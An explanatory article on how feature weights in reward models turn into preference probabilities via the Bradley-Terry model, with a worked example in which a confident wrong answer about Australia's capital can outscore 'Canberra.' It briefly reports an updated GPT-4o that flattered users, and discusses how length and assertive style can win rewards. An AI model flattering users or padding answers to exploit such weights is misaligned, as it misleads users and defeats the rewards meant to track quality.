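# How the weights on facts, helpfulness, style and length decide which of two answers a reward model prefers

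## What is a reward model, and what does it weigh?

A reward model scores an answer to a prompt with a single number, called the reward, which is meant to track how good people would judge the answer to be. The prompt is whatever a user asks, and the answer usually comes from a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers mainly use the reward to pick the best of several answers and to train language models to write answers that score higher. Researchers call a language model trained this way the policy.

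A reward model ranks answers with a single number, so it has to trade off the ways they differ, whether or not anybody chose those trade-offs. For example, one answer may be correct but curt, and another fluent but wrong. The simplest reward models make the trade-offs explicit by rating an answer on a few features, multiplying each rating by a weight, and adding up the results. Most reward models in use are more complex, and describing them as if they worked this way causes a good deal of confusion.

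### Why developers want a number

During training, a policy writes an answer, an algorithm makes the policy more or less likely to write answers of that kind, and the cycle repeats a very large number of times. Each update requires a judgment of the answer. A program can judge the answer when the task has a checkable result, as with a sum or a game of chess, but no program can check whether a letter of condolence is good. People can judge the letter, but not fast enough to do so for every update.

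In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Such agents may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and having a person judge all of it would have been "prohibitively expensive". So they asked people to judge less than 1% of what the agents did, and trained a second model, the reward model, on those judgements to score the rest.

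They also asked people to watch two clips, each a second or two long, and pick the better one instead of giving marks. Comparisons were easier for people to give in some tasks, and equally useful for learning what they wanted. The reason is familiar from grading essays, where two graders can agree that one essay is better than another but disagree about whether it deserves a seven or a five.

Christiano and colleagues turned people's choices into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the gap between two scores. They liken it to Elo ratings in chess. A player's rating can't be observed directly, so it is estimated from game results, and the gap between two players' ratings then predicts their next game. With answers, the gap is the reward difference (the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B,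 for the same prompt). The sigmoid function turns this difference into the preference probability, the modelled chance that a person would prefer A to B.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to text. People read a Reddit post and chose the better of two summaries. A reward model learned from about 64,000 of these choices, and a policy then trained on the reward model's scores. People preferred the policy's summaries to those the posts' own writers had supplied. But the policy had also learned to write longer summaries, and length differences explained about a third of people's preference for its summaries over those from a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

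Two years later the same approach produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), hired labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since four ranked answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The reward model predicted about 72% of the labelers' choices, roughly as well as a second labeler would have, since the labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That is encouraging, but the model learned the preferences of about 40 contractors working to OpenAI's instructions, and it predicted just under 70% of the choices made by labelers whose rankings weren't used in its training.

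Ouyang and colleagues also used their reward model's score to choose which version of a language model to keep, and to judge a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put in front of GPT-3's prompts. A common use is to generate many answers to one prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, which researchers call best-of-n sampling. Developers can also fine-tune a language model on the winning answers, which combines selection with training.

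*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the reward as a learned preference signal, not necessarily a calibrated probability that the answer is correct. The usual reward model is trained only on which answer somebody liked more, so it also learns from the choices of people who were fooled. Some models do estimate correctness. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes "outcome reward models", which learn from answers labeled right or wrong, but he calls them a relatively niche area.

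### Four features and the capital of Australia

Suppose a user asks, "What is the capital of Australia?" Answer A is "Canberra." Answer B is "The capital of Australia is Sydney, the country's largest and best-known city. Set on a spectacular natural harbour, it is home to the Opera House and the Harbour Bridge, and it has long been the centre of the nation's political life." Answer A is correct, while Answer B sounds confident throughout and gets much of the other detail right but names the wrong capital, which is all the user asked about.

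To compare the two with a weighted sum, a developer first needs features. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, define a feature as any number that a prompt and an answer together determine. This deliberately broad definition covers both a character count and a careful expert's rating. An answer's number on a feature is its feature score, and the feature's weight is how much each point of that score adds to or subtracts from the reward. Four features are enough for the Australian question.

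Factual correctness is whether an answer's claims are true. Answer A scores high and answer B scores low if the scorer knows the capital of Australia.

Helpfulness is how well the answer serves the person who asked. It is the hardest of the four to define, because definitions differ on whether a false answer can be helpful. Mu and colleagues require a "helpful" response to be complete and accurate. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) uses separate questions to score whether a reply helps the person who asked and whether it is factually correct. With separate scores, Answer B could get some credit for helpfulness, since it addresses the question and offers context.

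Style is how an answer is presented, including its formatting, its tone and how confident it sounds. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts line breaks to measure paragraphs and exclamation marks to measure enthusiasm. Confidence is harder to count and takes more judgement. It matters most in the Australian case, because Answer B states a falsehood in the tone of a guidebook. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists a preference for assertive language "even when confidence does not reflect correctness" among the ways a reward model can go wrong.

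Length is the simplest of the four properties. It is a count of characters, words or tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write). Answer A is one word long and B is more than forty. Long answers are often better because they contain more, so preferring them is not automatically a fault. Length bias is a preference for an answer because of its length rather than its content.

Facts, helpfulness, style and length are defined separately but are hard to separate in practice. Go and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, score replies on more than a dozen features, and one of their examples closely resembles Answer B. In it, a reply about the history of the Mona Lisa credited the painting to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica in the late 18th century". On a scale where zero is the average reply, GPT-3.5 gave this false reply 0.859 for helpfulness and 0.278 for factuality. The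 false reply got the same score for detail as a reply that correctly named Leonardo. The correct reply did score higher on factuality, at 1.690, and on how well it took the user's context into account, where the false one scored slightly below average. Any errors in the feature scores carry through to the weighted sum.

### Three things that share the name

People say "reward model" for at least three different constructions, and the word "weight" does not mean the same thing in all of them.

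The simplest kind of reward model is a formula. Go and colleagues built one that combines GPT-3.5's feature scores with the answer's length, and fitted the weights to people's choices between pairs of assistant replies. The weight on helpfulness was 0.246, on factual correctness 0.187, on readability 0.184 and on length 0.101. All the features were on a common scale, so the weights are comparable. A typical increase in length raised the score a little over half as much as a typical increase in factual correctness. The formula also rewarded "enough detail" separately, with a weight of 0.235.

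Those weights don't measure how much people care about facts. When Go and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with a smaller scoring model, Flan-T5, the weight on helpfulness fell to 0.037 and the weight on factual correctness rose to 0.227, even though the human choices were the same. When features overlap, as most of these did, weight can shift from one to another. Still, when the researchers used the formula to pick the best of 16 answers, another language model, Claude 2, preferred the pick to a random answer 81% of the time, against 59% for a conventional reward model fitted to the same choices. A conventional model with much more training data reached 83%, however, so the readable formula may help mostly when data are scarce.

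Developers also add formulas of this kind to other reward models. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI added a weighted sum of about 20 features to the score of an existing reward model, to control how a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. One feature was the probability that a refusal contains judgemental language. A weight in such a sum is large or small only relative to the other terms, as OpenAI found in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains on several reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, whether they help and whether users like them. An update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users and validated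 their doubts, and the company began withdrawing it within days.

Many developers now use rubric rewards, in which a language model acting as judge scores an answer against a list of written criteria and a program averages the scores. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that equal weights do not give the criteria equal influence. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by how far the judge's score moves when an answer really does meet it. If the score moves by 20 points for correctness and 5 for tone, correctness has four times the influence at the same weight. Fan and colleagues found that these movements averaged about 22 points for one judge and varied a lot between criteria. Rescaling every criterion to the same movement lowered the share of answer groups in exactly the right order from 75% to 70%, partly because scaling up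 a criterion with small movements also scales up its noise.

In a second kind of reward model, a neural network rates several attributes of an answer and a weighted sum combines the ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a network to predict scores for 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A smaller network sets the weights for each prompt, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. A developer can print the scores and weights for any prompt to see what drove the total, but can't see why the network gave Answer B a particular score for correctness. Most of the attribute scores were correlated with verbosity, so the total would have favoured long answers even with no weight on verbosity itself. Wang and colleagues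 corrected for this by subtracting a share of the verbosity score from each attribute score until the correlation disappeared.

The most common kind of reward model, as Lambert describes it, is a language model with a small added layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the answer and produces one number. Training on people's choices adjusts the whole model until preferred answers tend to get the higher number. *Open Rubric System* (2026) calls such models the standard in training from human feedback, but notes that they reduce quite different preferences to a single number. They do not compute that number as a weighted sum of features such as length. A network's "weights" are its internal parameters. The InstructGPT reward model had six billion of them, and no single one sets how much length counts.

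Someone who says that a reward model of this last kind "puts too much weight on length" is describing its behaviour, which has to be found by testing. One approach is to look inside the network. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) sets six tasks, each for a different dimension of preference, to find out which dimensions a reward model uses when it scores an answer. Another approach is to vary the answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school maths problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming less correct, and produces three answers to each: a correct one of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184, and a correct one padded to about 477. If the reward differs between the two correct answers, correctness cannot be the cause.

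A reward model that consistently scores padded answers higher across many questions behaves as if it had a positive weight on length, and we can estimate the size of that weight. The estimate applies only to those questions and answers. No single parameter in the network corresponds to this weight, and on other kinds of prompts the estimate may be smaller or negative.

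## How do weighted scores become a preference probability?

In the simplest reward model, the formula, a reader can follow every weight by hand. The calculation starts by scoring each answer. If an answer has feature scores f₁, f₂ and so on, and the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, its reward is

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

or r = Σ wᵢfᵢ for short, where Σ means "add up over all the features". The next step is to subtract one reward from the other. Both answers share the same weights, so the subtraction also works feature by feature:

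r(A) − r(B) = Σ wᵢ (fᵢ(A) − fᵢ(B))

Finally, the sigmoid turns this reward difference into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where e is about 2.718.

Suppose a scorer rates the two answers about the capital of Australia, A ("Canberra.") and B (the confident paragraph about Sydney), from 0 to 1 on each feature, with longer answers getting higher length scores. A developer sets the weights at 3 for facts, 2 for helpfulness, 1 for style and 0.5 for length. These numbers are made up for illustration.

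| Feature | Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Gap (A − B) | Contribution (weight × gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Helpfulness | 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Style | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Length | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Total reward | | 4.65 | 3.35 | | +1.3 |

The reward difference is 1.3, and the sigmoid of 1.3 is 0.79, so the model predicts that people would choose "Canberra." in about 79 of 100 comparisons. B leads on the other three features, but after weighting those leads total only 1.1, compared with 2.4 for A's lead on facts. B would win if the weight on facts were small enough.

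According to the *Bradley-Terry model* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Springall proposed the formula above in 1973, setting the logarithm of an item's strength equal to a weighted sum of measured variables. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies this idea to a French chatbot arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The study predicts each vote from the gap between the two models' ratings plus the differences between their answers on features of presentation. It warns against reading these ratings as "pure skill", since they also reflect everything the listed features miss. The four-feature formula has no such ratings, so a quality that none of its features measures has no effect on the predicted preference.

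Reward models that read the text can also take explicit features as input. The one in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) receives the prompt and answer along with the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal and how closely it matches the prompt in meaning. According to *Probing Preference Representations*, even an ordinary neural reward model ends in a weighted sum, but of the network's internal values rather than named features.

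*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats a weighted sum over the dimensions of quality as the ideal that a single reward should approximate. It also warns that if the better answers in the training data are often detailed or polite, a model may raise the weight on detail or politeness for every prompt, even where they are irrelevant. A formula with fixed weights has the same problem, because it counts length as much for a question with a one-word answer as for a request for an essay.

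### Reading the sigmoid

The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

| Reward difference (A − B) | Preference probability for A | Odds for A |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.14 to 1 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.37 to 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1.3 | 0.79 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 20 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 148 to 1 |

Going from a tie to a one-point lead raises the probability by 23 percentage points, while extending the lead from three points to five raises it by only four. The probability never reaches 0 or 1, so the model always predicts some chance that a person picks the answer with the lower reward.

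The odds column has a simpler pattern, in which each extra point of reward difference multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The odds are p/(1−p), the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses. If p is the sigmoid of the reward difference z, then 1−p equals e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)), and dividing p by that leaves e^z. The reward difference is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A, called the log-odds.

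The contributions add up in the reward difference, so their effects on the odds multiply. In the Canberra example, factual correctness multiplies the odds for A by 11, helpfulness by 0.82, style by 0.61 and length by 0.67. The product is about 3.7, which matches the odds in the table.

Readers who know chess ratings can convert reward differences into rating gaps. *What Wins a Vote?* follows the usual convention that a 400-point rating gap means tenfold odds. Tenfold odds correspond to a reward difference of about 2.3, so a difference of 1.3 equals a gap of about 226 rating points.

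### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard justification for the sigmoid is the Bradley-Terry model, which originally gave each item a positive strength and defined the chance that A beats B as A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Lambert shows that if each strength is e^r, where r is the reward, dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by A's strength gives the sigmoid of the reward difference. In the Canberra example, the strengths are e^4.65, about 104.6, and e^3.35, about 28.5, so the probability is 104.6/(104.6 + 28.5), which is again 0.79.

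The idea goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to measure things with no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. The same person comparing the same two specimens will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other, so Thurstone reasoned that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate around some most common value. Thurstone could then infer the distance between two specimens' most common values from how often people preferred one to the other. Thurstone described the fluctuations with the normal distribution, or bell curve.

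*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from a general principle about choice, so some writers call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

Hamilton and colleagues collect many other derivations of the Bradley-Terry model, some from axioms and some from games, including conkers. One of the clearest, which I. J. Good published in 1955, assumes only that odds multiply. If the odds for A against B are 3.7 to 1, and the odds for B against a third answer C are 2 to 1, then the odds for A against C must be 7.4 to 1. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds. If log-odds always add up this way, each answer must have a score, and the log-odds between two answers must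 be the difference between their scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

Luce's principle holds that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that this principle is consistent with people maximising utility, according to *Logit* (Train, 2012), a textbook chapter on the same formula as economists use it.

But the principle is easy to doubt when two answers are nearly identical. Suppose someone adds a third answer, "It's Canberra.", with the same reward as A, "Canberra." In a three-way choice, the model lowers B's share from 21% to 12% and A's share in the same proportion. In reality, most people who chose the new answer would probably have chosen A otherwise. Luce expected the principle to hold for simple decisions and to be less reliable for complex ones that people make in stages. This problem matters little for a reward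 model that learns from pairs, but some developers train on rankings of several answers at once, using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that makes the same assumption.

The sigmoid also has an interpretation close to Thurstone's, in which chance adds a random amount to the reward difference each time somebody compares the two answers, and the person picks A if the total is above zero. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves that if the random amount follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve with slightly fatter tails, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. A bell curve with the same spread would give "Canberra." a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.79. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two versions usually fit data about equally well.

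The formula is popular partly because it can be derived in many ways, but that is not evidence that raters behave as it assumes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that the model assumes preferences depend only on reward differences and are transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Real preferences violate both assumptions. For example, three raters might rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No three rewards can reproduce that pattern, because the answer with the highest reward would not lose to either of the others.

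### What the probability ignores

Adding the same number to both rewards changes nothing. If c is any constant,

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

and the sigmoid only ever receives the difference. A feature on which both answers score the same drops out for the same reason, however large its weight.

A single reward therefore has no meaning as a probability. Putting each reward through the sigmoid would give A's answer, "Canberra.", with a reward of 4.65, a 99% chance of being good, and the wrong answer, with 3.35, a 97% chance. Subtracting 4 from both rewards would change these figures to 66% and 34% without changing the comparison between the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends a separate calibration step for anyone who needs a real probability from a reward, for instance to decide whether an answer is safe enough to release.

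Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the model's certainty but not which answer wins. Doubling them doubles the reward difference from 1.3 to 2.6 and raises the probability for "Canberra." from 0.79 to 0.93. Halving them lowers the probability to 0.66. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* calls the reward "scale-free" because only differences matter, but this wording is loose, since the reward's zero point is arbitrary but its scale affects the probability.

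The scale of the weights reflects how noisy people's choices are. Similarly, in Thurstone's method the zero of the scale is arbitrary and the unit is the amount by which impressions fluctuate. Doubling every weight has the same effect on the probabilities as halving the noise. This is one reason the weights of two reward models can't be compared directly. If the weight on factual correctness is 3 in one model and 6 in another, facts may matter more in the second, or its developers may only have fitted it to more consistent raters. Ratios of weights within each model are safer to compare.

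### Rewards for different prompts

The free constant can differ between prompts. The Bradley-Terry model only compares answers to the same prompt, so a developer could add 10 to the reward of every answer about Australia and subtract 10 from the reward of every answer about cooking without changing any predicted preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, in training, shifting the rewards of both answers to a prompt by the same amount leaves the model's fit to the data unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the shift.

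This does no harm when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt. It can matter a lot when the developer uses rewards to filter answers to many prompts, for example to keep the top 30% as training data. The wrong answer about Sydney has a reward of 3.35. If the best poem about autumn has a reward of 3.1, the filter ranks the wrong answer above it, though no rater compared the two.

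In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts, each with four answers that humans had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and had six reward models each select the 30% of answers with the highest rewards. The selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then estimated each prompt's typical reward from a separate set of answers and subtracted it from the rewards for that prompt. This kept the ranking within every prompt the same, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers and lowered the average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

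So the offsets between prompts carried useful information, even in the three models trained only on pairwise comparisons, which don't determine the offsets. But the offsets didn't faithfully reflect human ratings. On a second dataset, people's ratings hardly varied between prompts after the researchers accounted for variation between answers to the same prompt, while 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' rewards was between prompts. A fixed cutoff also transferred poorly. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the first dataset kept 46% to 60% in the second dataset, though the two datasets also differ in their answers and raters.

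Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained pairs of small reward models that differed only in what they learned. One learned the rating gaps between answers to a prompt, and the other also learned the prompt's average rating. The gaps-only model was slightly better at picking the better of two answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3% at the larger size), but the answers it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower on average. A developer who wants rewards to be comparable across prompts has to train for that separately.

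### Influence is weight times gap

A feature's influence on a comparison is its weight multiplied by the gap between the two answers' scores on that feature. In the table above, the weight on helpfulness is four times the weight on length, but length moved the result twice as much because the answers differ by 0.8 on length and only 0.1 on helpfulness. The same rule applied to the rubric criteria that Fan and colleagues studied.

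Units matter for the same reason. The length score in the example runs from 0 to 1, but a developer might use the raw word count instead. Answer B is 40 words longer than answer A, so a weight of 0.01 per word would add 0.4 in B's favour, the same as the current weight of 0.5 does. Length would matter just as much for this pair, even though its weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.01 while the weight on factual correctness stayed at 3.

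The two versions treat longer answers differently. On the scale from 0 to 1, length can add at most 0.5 to the reward. With a raw word count and a weight of 0.01 per word, 300 extra words add 3 points, as much as an answer gains by going from completely wrong to completely right. A thousand extra words add 10 points. Because a raw count has no upper limit, length can outweigh everything else in long answers, even if the same weight has little effect on short ones.

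Weights are comparable only when the features share a scale, as they do in Go and colleagues' formula. Even then, the weights describe typical pairs. When two answers are equally correct, the weight on correctness has no effect, and the preference depends on other features, such as style or length.

### How sensitive the probability is

It is often useful to know how far the preference probability would move if one weight were slightly different. The slope of the sigmoid at any point is p(1−p). Raising weight wᵢ by a small amount changes the reward difference by that amount times the gap fᵢ(A) − fᵢ(B). Multiplying the two gives the sensitivity:

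p(1−p) × (fᵢ(A) − fᵢ(B))

For the Canberra pair, p(1−p) is about 0.168. The sensitivity is +0.135 for the weight on factual correctness, −0.017 for helpfulness, −0.084 for style and −0.135 for length. The sensitivities for correctness and length are equal and opposite, although one weight is six times the other, because their score gaps are equal and opposite and the weights enter the formula only through p. Adding 0.1 to the weight on correctness raises the probability by a little over one percentage point, and the same increase in the weight on length lowers it by about as much.

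The factor p(1−p) is largest, at 0.25, when the two answers tie. *Week 4*, a set of econometrics lecture slides, notes that for this formula in general, effects are largest at a probability of 0.5 and small near 0 or 1. At a probability of 0.99, the sensitivity to the weight on correctness would be only 0.008. If a developer has the weights somewhat wrong, the errors will therefore mostly affect close comparisons, while lopsided ones will come out the same way.

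A small error in one of A's feature scores changes the probability by about p(1−p) times the feature's weight times the size of the error, so the heavily weighted features need the most accurate scores. If the scorer gave "Canberra." 0.9 for correctness instead of 1.0, perhaps because the answer is so short, the probability would fall from 0.79 to 0.73. The same error in the length score would change it by less than one percentage point.

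### A definite ranking and an uncertain vote

The weights and scores determine which answer has the higher reward. "Canberra." has 4.65 and the paragraph about Sydney has 3.35. A developer who uses the model to keep the better answer will therefore keep "Canberra." every time, and would do the same if the preference probability were 0.51 or 0.99.

The probability describes which answer people would pick, not how likely it is that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Thurstone's law originally described a single judge comparing the same pair many times, in which case 0.79 is how often that judge would pick "Canberra." Reward models usually learn from many raters who each see a pair once, so 0.79 is the share of raters who would pick it. Two random raters would then agree on this pair about two-thirds of the time, because the chance that both pick A (0.79²) plus the chance that both pick B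 (0.21²) is about 0.67. That isn't far from the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers.

Thurstone thought it was safe to move from one judge to a group unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Raters of chatbot answers may well split in this way. Suppose half of them care mostly about facts, which gives a reward difference of +4, and the other half like a full, confident answer, which gives −1.4. The average difference is still 1.3, and a model using this average would predict that 79% of raters prefer "Canberra." But 98% of the first group and only 20% of the second would choose it, or 59% overall.

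## When does a short correct answer lose to a longer, confident one?

With the weights from the Canberra example (3 for facts, 2 for helpfulness, 1 for style and 0.5 for length), the model gives "Canberra." (A) a 79% chance of beating the confident paragraph about Sydney (B). That chance comes from a reward difference of 1.3, and the model prefers B once the difference drops below zero. Each row of the table makes one change to the original example, except for one row that makes two.

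| Change | Reward difference (A − B) | Preference probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.3 | 0.79 |
| Length weight from 0.5 to 2 | +0.1 | 0.52 |
| Length weight from 0.5 to 3 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| Style weight from 1 to 2.5 | +0.55 | 0.63 |
| Style weight from 1 to 5 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| Style weight to 2.5 and length weight to 2 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| Scorer gives B 0.8 for facts instead of 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

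The last row uses the original weights. B wins there because the scorer missed most of B's flaws.

### Break-even weights

The break-even weight is the value of one weight at which the two answers tie, with the other weights held fixed. To find it for length, keep the other three contributions (+2.4 for facts, −0.2 for helpfulness and −0.5 for style) and solve for the length weight w:

2.4 − 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.8w = 0

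w = 1.7 / 0.8 = 2.125

The same steps work for any feature. We add up the contributions of the other features and divide by B's lead on that feature.

| Feature | Current weight | Break-even weight | B wins if the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 3 | 1.375 | lower |
| Helpfulness | 2 | 15 | higher |
| Style | 1 | 3.6 | higher |
| Length | 0.5 | 2.125 | higher |

When the length weight rises from 2.1 to 2.2, crossing the break-even point, the probability that A is preferred falls only from 0.505 to 0.485. But a developer who keeps only the higher-scoring answer goes from always keeping "Canberra." to never keeping it.

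A longer answer can win without any change to the weights. With the raw word count from the previous section, at 0.01 per word, B ties with A once it is 170 words longer, assuming its other scores stay the same.

The two answers nearly tie on helpfulness, so its break-even weight is very high. UK government guidance on choosing between policy options, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (updated in 2024), gives an example in which changing the weights changes the winner. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15% on four criteria, option A beats option C 85 points to 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10%, C wins 83 to 82.5.

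Officials who follow this guidance set the weights after seeing how much the options differ, so a criterion on which the options are about equal gets a low weight. A developer using a reward formula has to fix the weights before seeing how much the answers in each pair differ, so a weight that is harmless for most pairs may be past the break-even point for some.

### Moderate changes add up

Raising either the style weight to 2.5 or the length weight to 2 leaves "Canberra." ahead, but raising both reverses the choice because their effects on the reward difference add. The style change reduces A's lead by 0.75 and the length change reduces it by 1.2. The total, 1.95, is more than A's original lead of 1.3. A developer who tested the two weights separately would miss the reversal.

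We can write the condition for both weights at once. After helpfulness, A's lead on facts is worth 2.2, so A wins as long as

0.5 × (style weight) + 0.8 × (length weight) < 2.2

The original weights use up 0.9 of this allowance. Style at 2.5 and length at 2 use up 2.85.

Raising the weight on facts can restore the correct choice. With the length weight at 3, B's leads on the other features total 3.1, so the fact weight has to exceed 3.1/0.8 = 3.875. The gaps on facts and length are the same size here, so each extra point of length weight needs one extra point of fact weight to offset it. A pair with a smaller factual gap would need a larger increase.

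### When no weights can reverse the choice

If A leads on every feature, it wins for any positive weights, because each term in the reward difference is a positive weight times a positive gap. Decision analysts call this dominance. It also holds if the answers tie on some features, provided A leads on at least one. The weights still determine how close the preference probability is to 1.

"Canberra." beats "Sydney." under any positive weights, because the two are equally short and plain and only "Canberra." is right. It can lose to the longer paragraph that gives the wrong answer, because that paragraph scores higher on helpfulness, style and length. A lead on even one feature is enough for a wrong answer to win under some set of positive weights, since a developer could make that feature's weight large enough to outweigh the rest. A wrong answer can nearly always be made longer, so nearly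 any short correct answer can lose under some weights.

A large enough weight on facts can protect correct answers. With scores from 0 to 1 and the original weights on the other features, a rival can gain at most 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 from helpfulness, style and length. The fact weight is 3, so even a completely correct answer could lose to a completely false one. To guarantee that the answer with the higher fact score wins, the fact weight has to exceed 3.5/0.8 = 4.375 when the fact scores differ by 0.8, and 17.5 when they differ by 0.2. Even then, a correct answer can lose if the scores are wrong.

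### Errors that the scorer misses

Suppose the scorer finds the details about the Opera House, the harbour and the bridge correct, and gives the paragraph 0.8 for factual correctness instead of 0.2. The gap on facts shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2, and its contribution from 2.4 to 0.6. The probability that A is preferred falls to 0.38, even though the weights are the same.

The reward model switches to the paragraph once the paragraph's fact score passes about 0.63. At a score of 0.8, the developer would need a fact weight above 5.5 to make the model prefer the correct answer. If the scorer misses the error entirely and gives both answers 1.0, A's probability is 0.25 at any fact weight, because the weight acts only on differences that the scorer detects. A larger fact weight can even make A less likely to win. If the scorer lowers the score of "Canberra." to 0.7 for offering no support and gives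 the paragraph 0.8, A's probability is 0.20, and doubling the fact weight lowers it to 0.15.

Earlier studies found that raters judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, according to the literature review in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). Confidence can therefore help an answer both through the style score and by making a false claim look true to whoever scores the facts. The longer answer's whole lead on style is worth 0.5, while raising its fact score from 0.2 to 0.8 is worth 1.8.

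Language models that score answers often make this kind of error. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer 500 factual questions, and it got 23% right. Various models then judged each answer with or without the reasoning behind it. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, it passed about half of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 86% with it. The reasoning was fluent and persuasive but rested on the same mistakes as the answers.

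A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, became stricter when it was given the reasoning. The share of wrong answers it passed fell from 29% to 8%, but the share of correct answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. Rejecting a correct answer also hurts A in the weighted sum, by lowering A's fact score rather than raising B's. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But Tu and colleagues also found that reasoning from a more capable model, DeepSeek-V3.1, made every judge more likely to pass wrong answers.

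Length may have a similar effect. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may mark very long wrong answers as correct. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had language models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and compared an automated examiner's grades with those of human judges. The automated examiner gave too much credit for verbosity and for matching the expected style, and occasionally gave near-passing marks to fatally flawed answers. One person commented that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

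### Capping the length score

If a length weight of 3 causes the problem, a developer can lower it. A developer who still wants length to count when answers are very short can instead cap the length score, so that it stops rising past a certain point. With a cap at 0.5, B's length score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and A's stays at 0.1. Length now favours B by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 instead of 2.4. The reward difference (A minus B) becomes +0.5, and the probability that the model prefers A rises from 0.33 to 0.62.

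At this weight, B still wins with any cap above about 0.67. A cap of 0.5 halves the length gap, which doubles the break-even weight from 2.125 to 4.25, but length still influences the result. Padding an answer beyond the cap adds nothing to its score.

In rubric rewards, a developer can limit every criterion this way, not just length. Fan and colleagues found that most wrong rankings came from pairs in which the judge's scores moved less on the criteria that the better answer met. For one judge, the raw scores ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the size of these movements favored the better answer, and 86% when it favored the worse one. They therefore estimated a typical high and low score for each group of answers and clipped scores beyond them, so that no single criterion could decide a comparison by an extreme score. Clipping ranked answers more accurately than any method they compared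 it with, including the plain sum.

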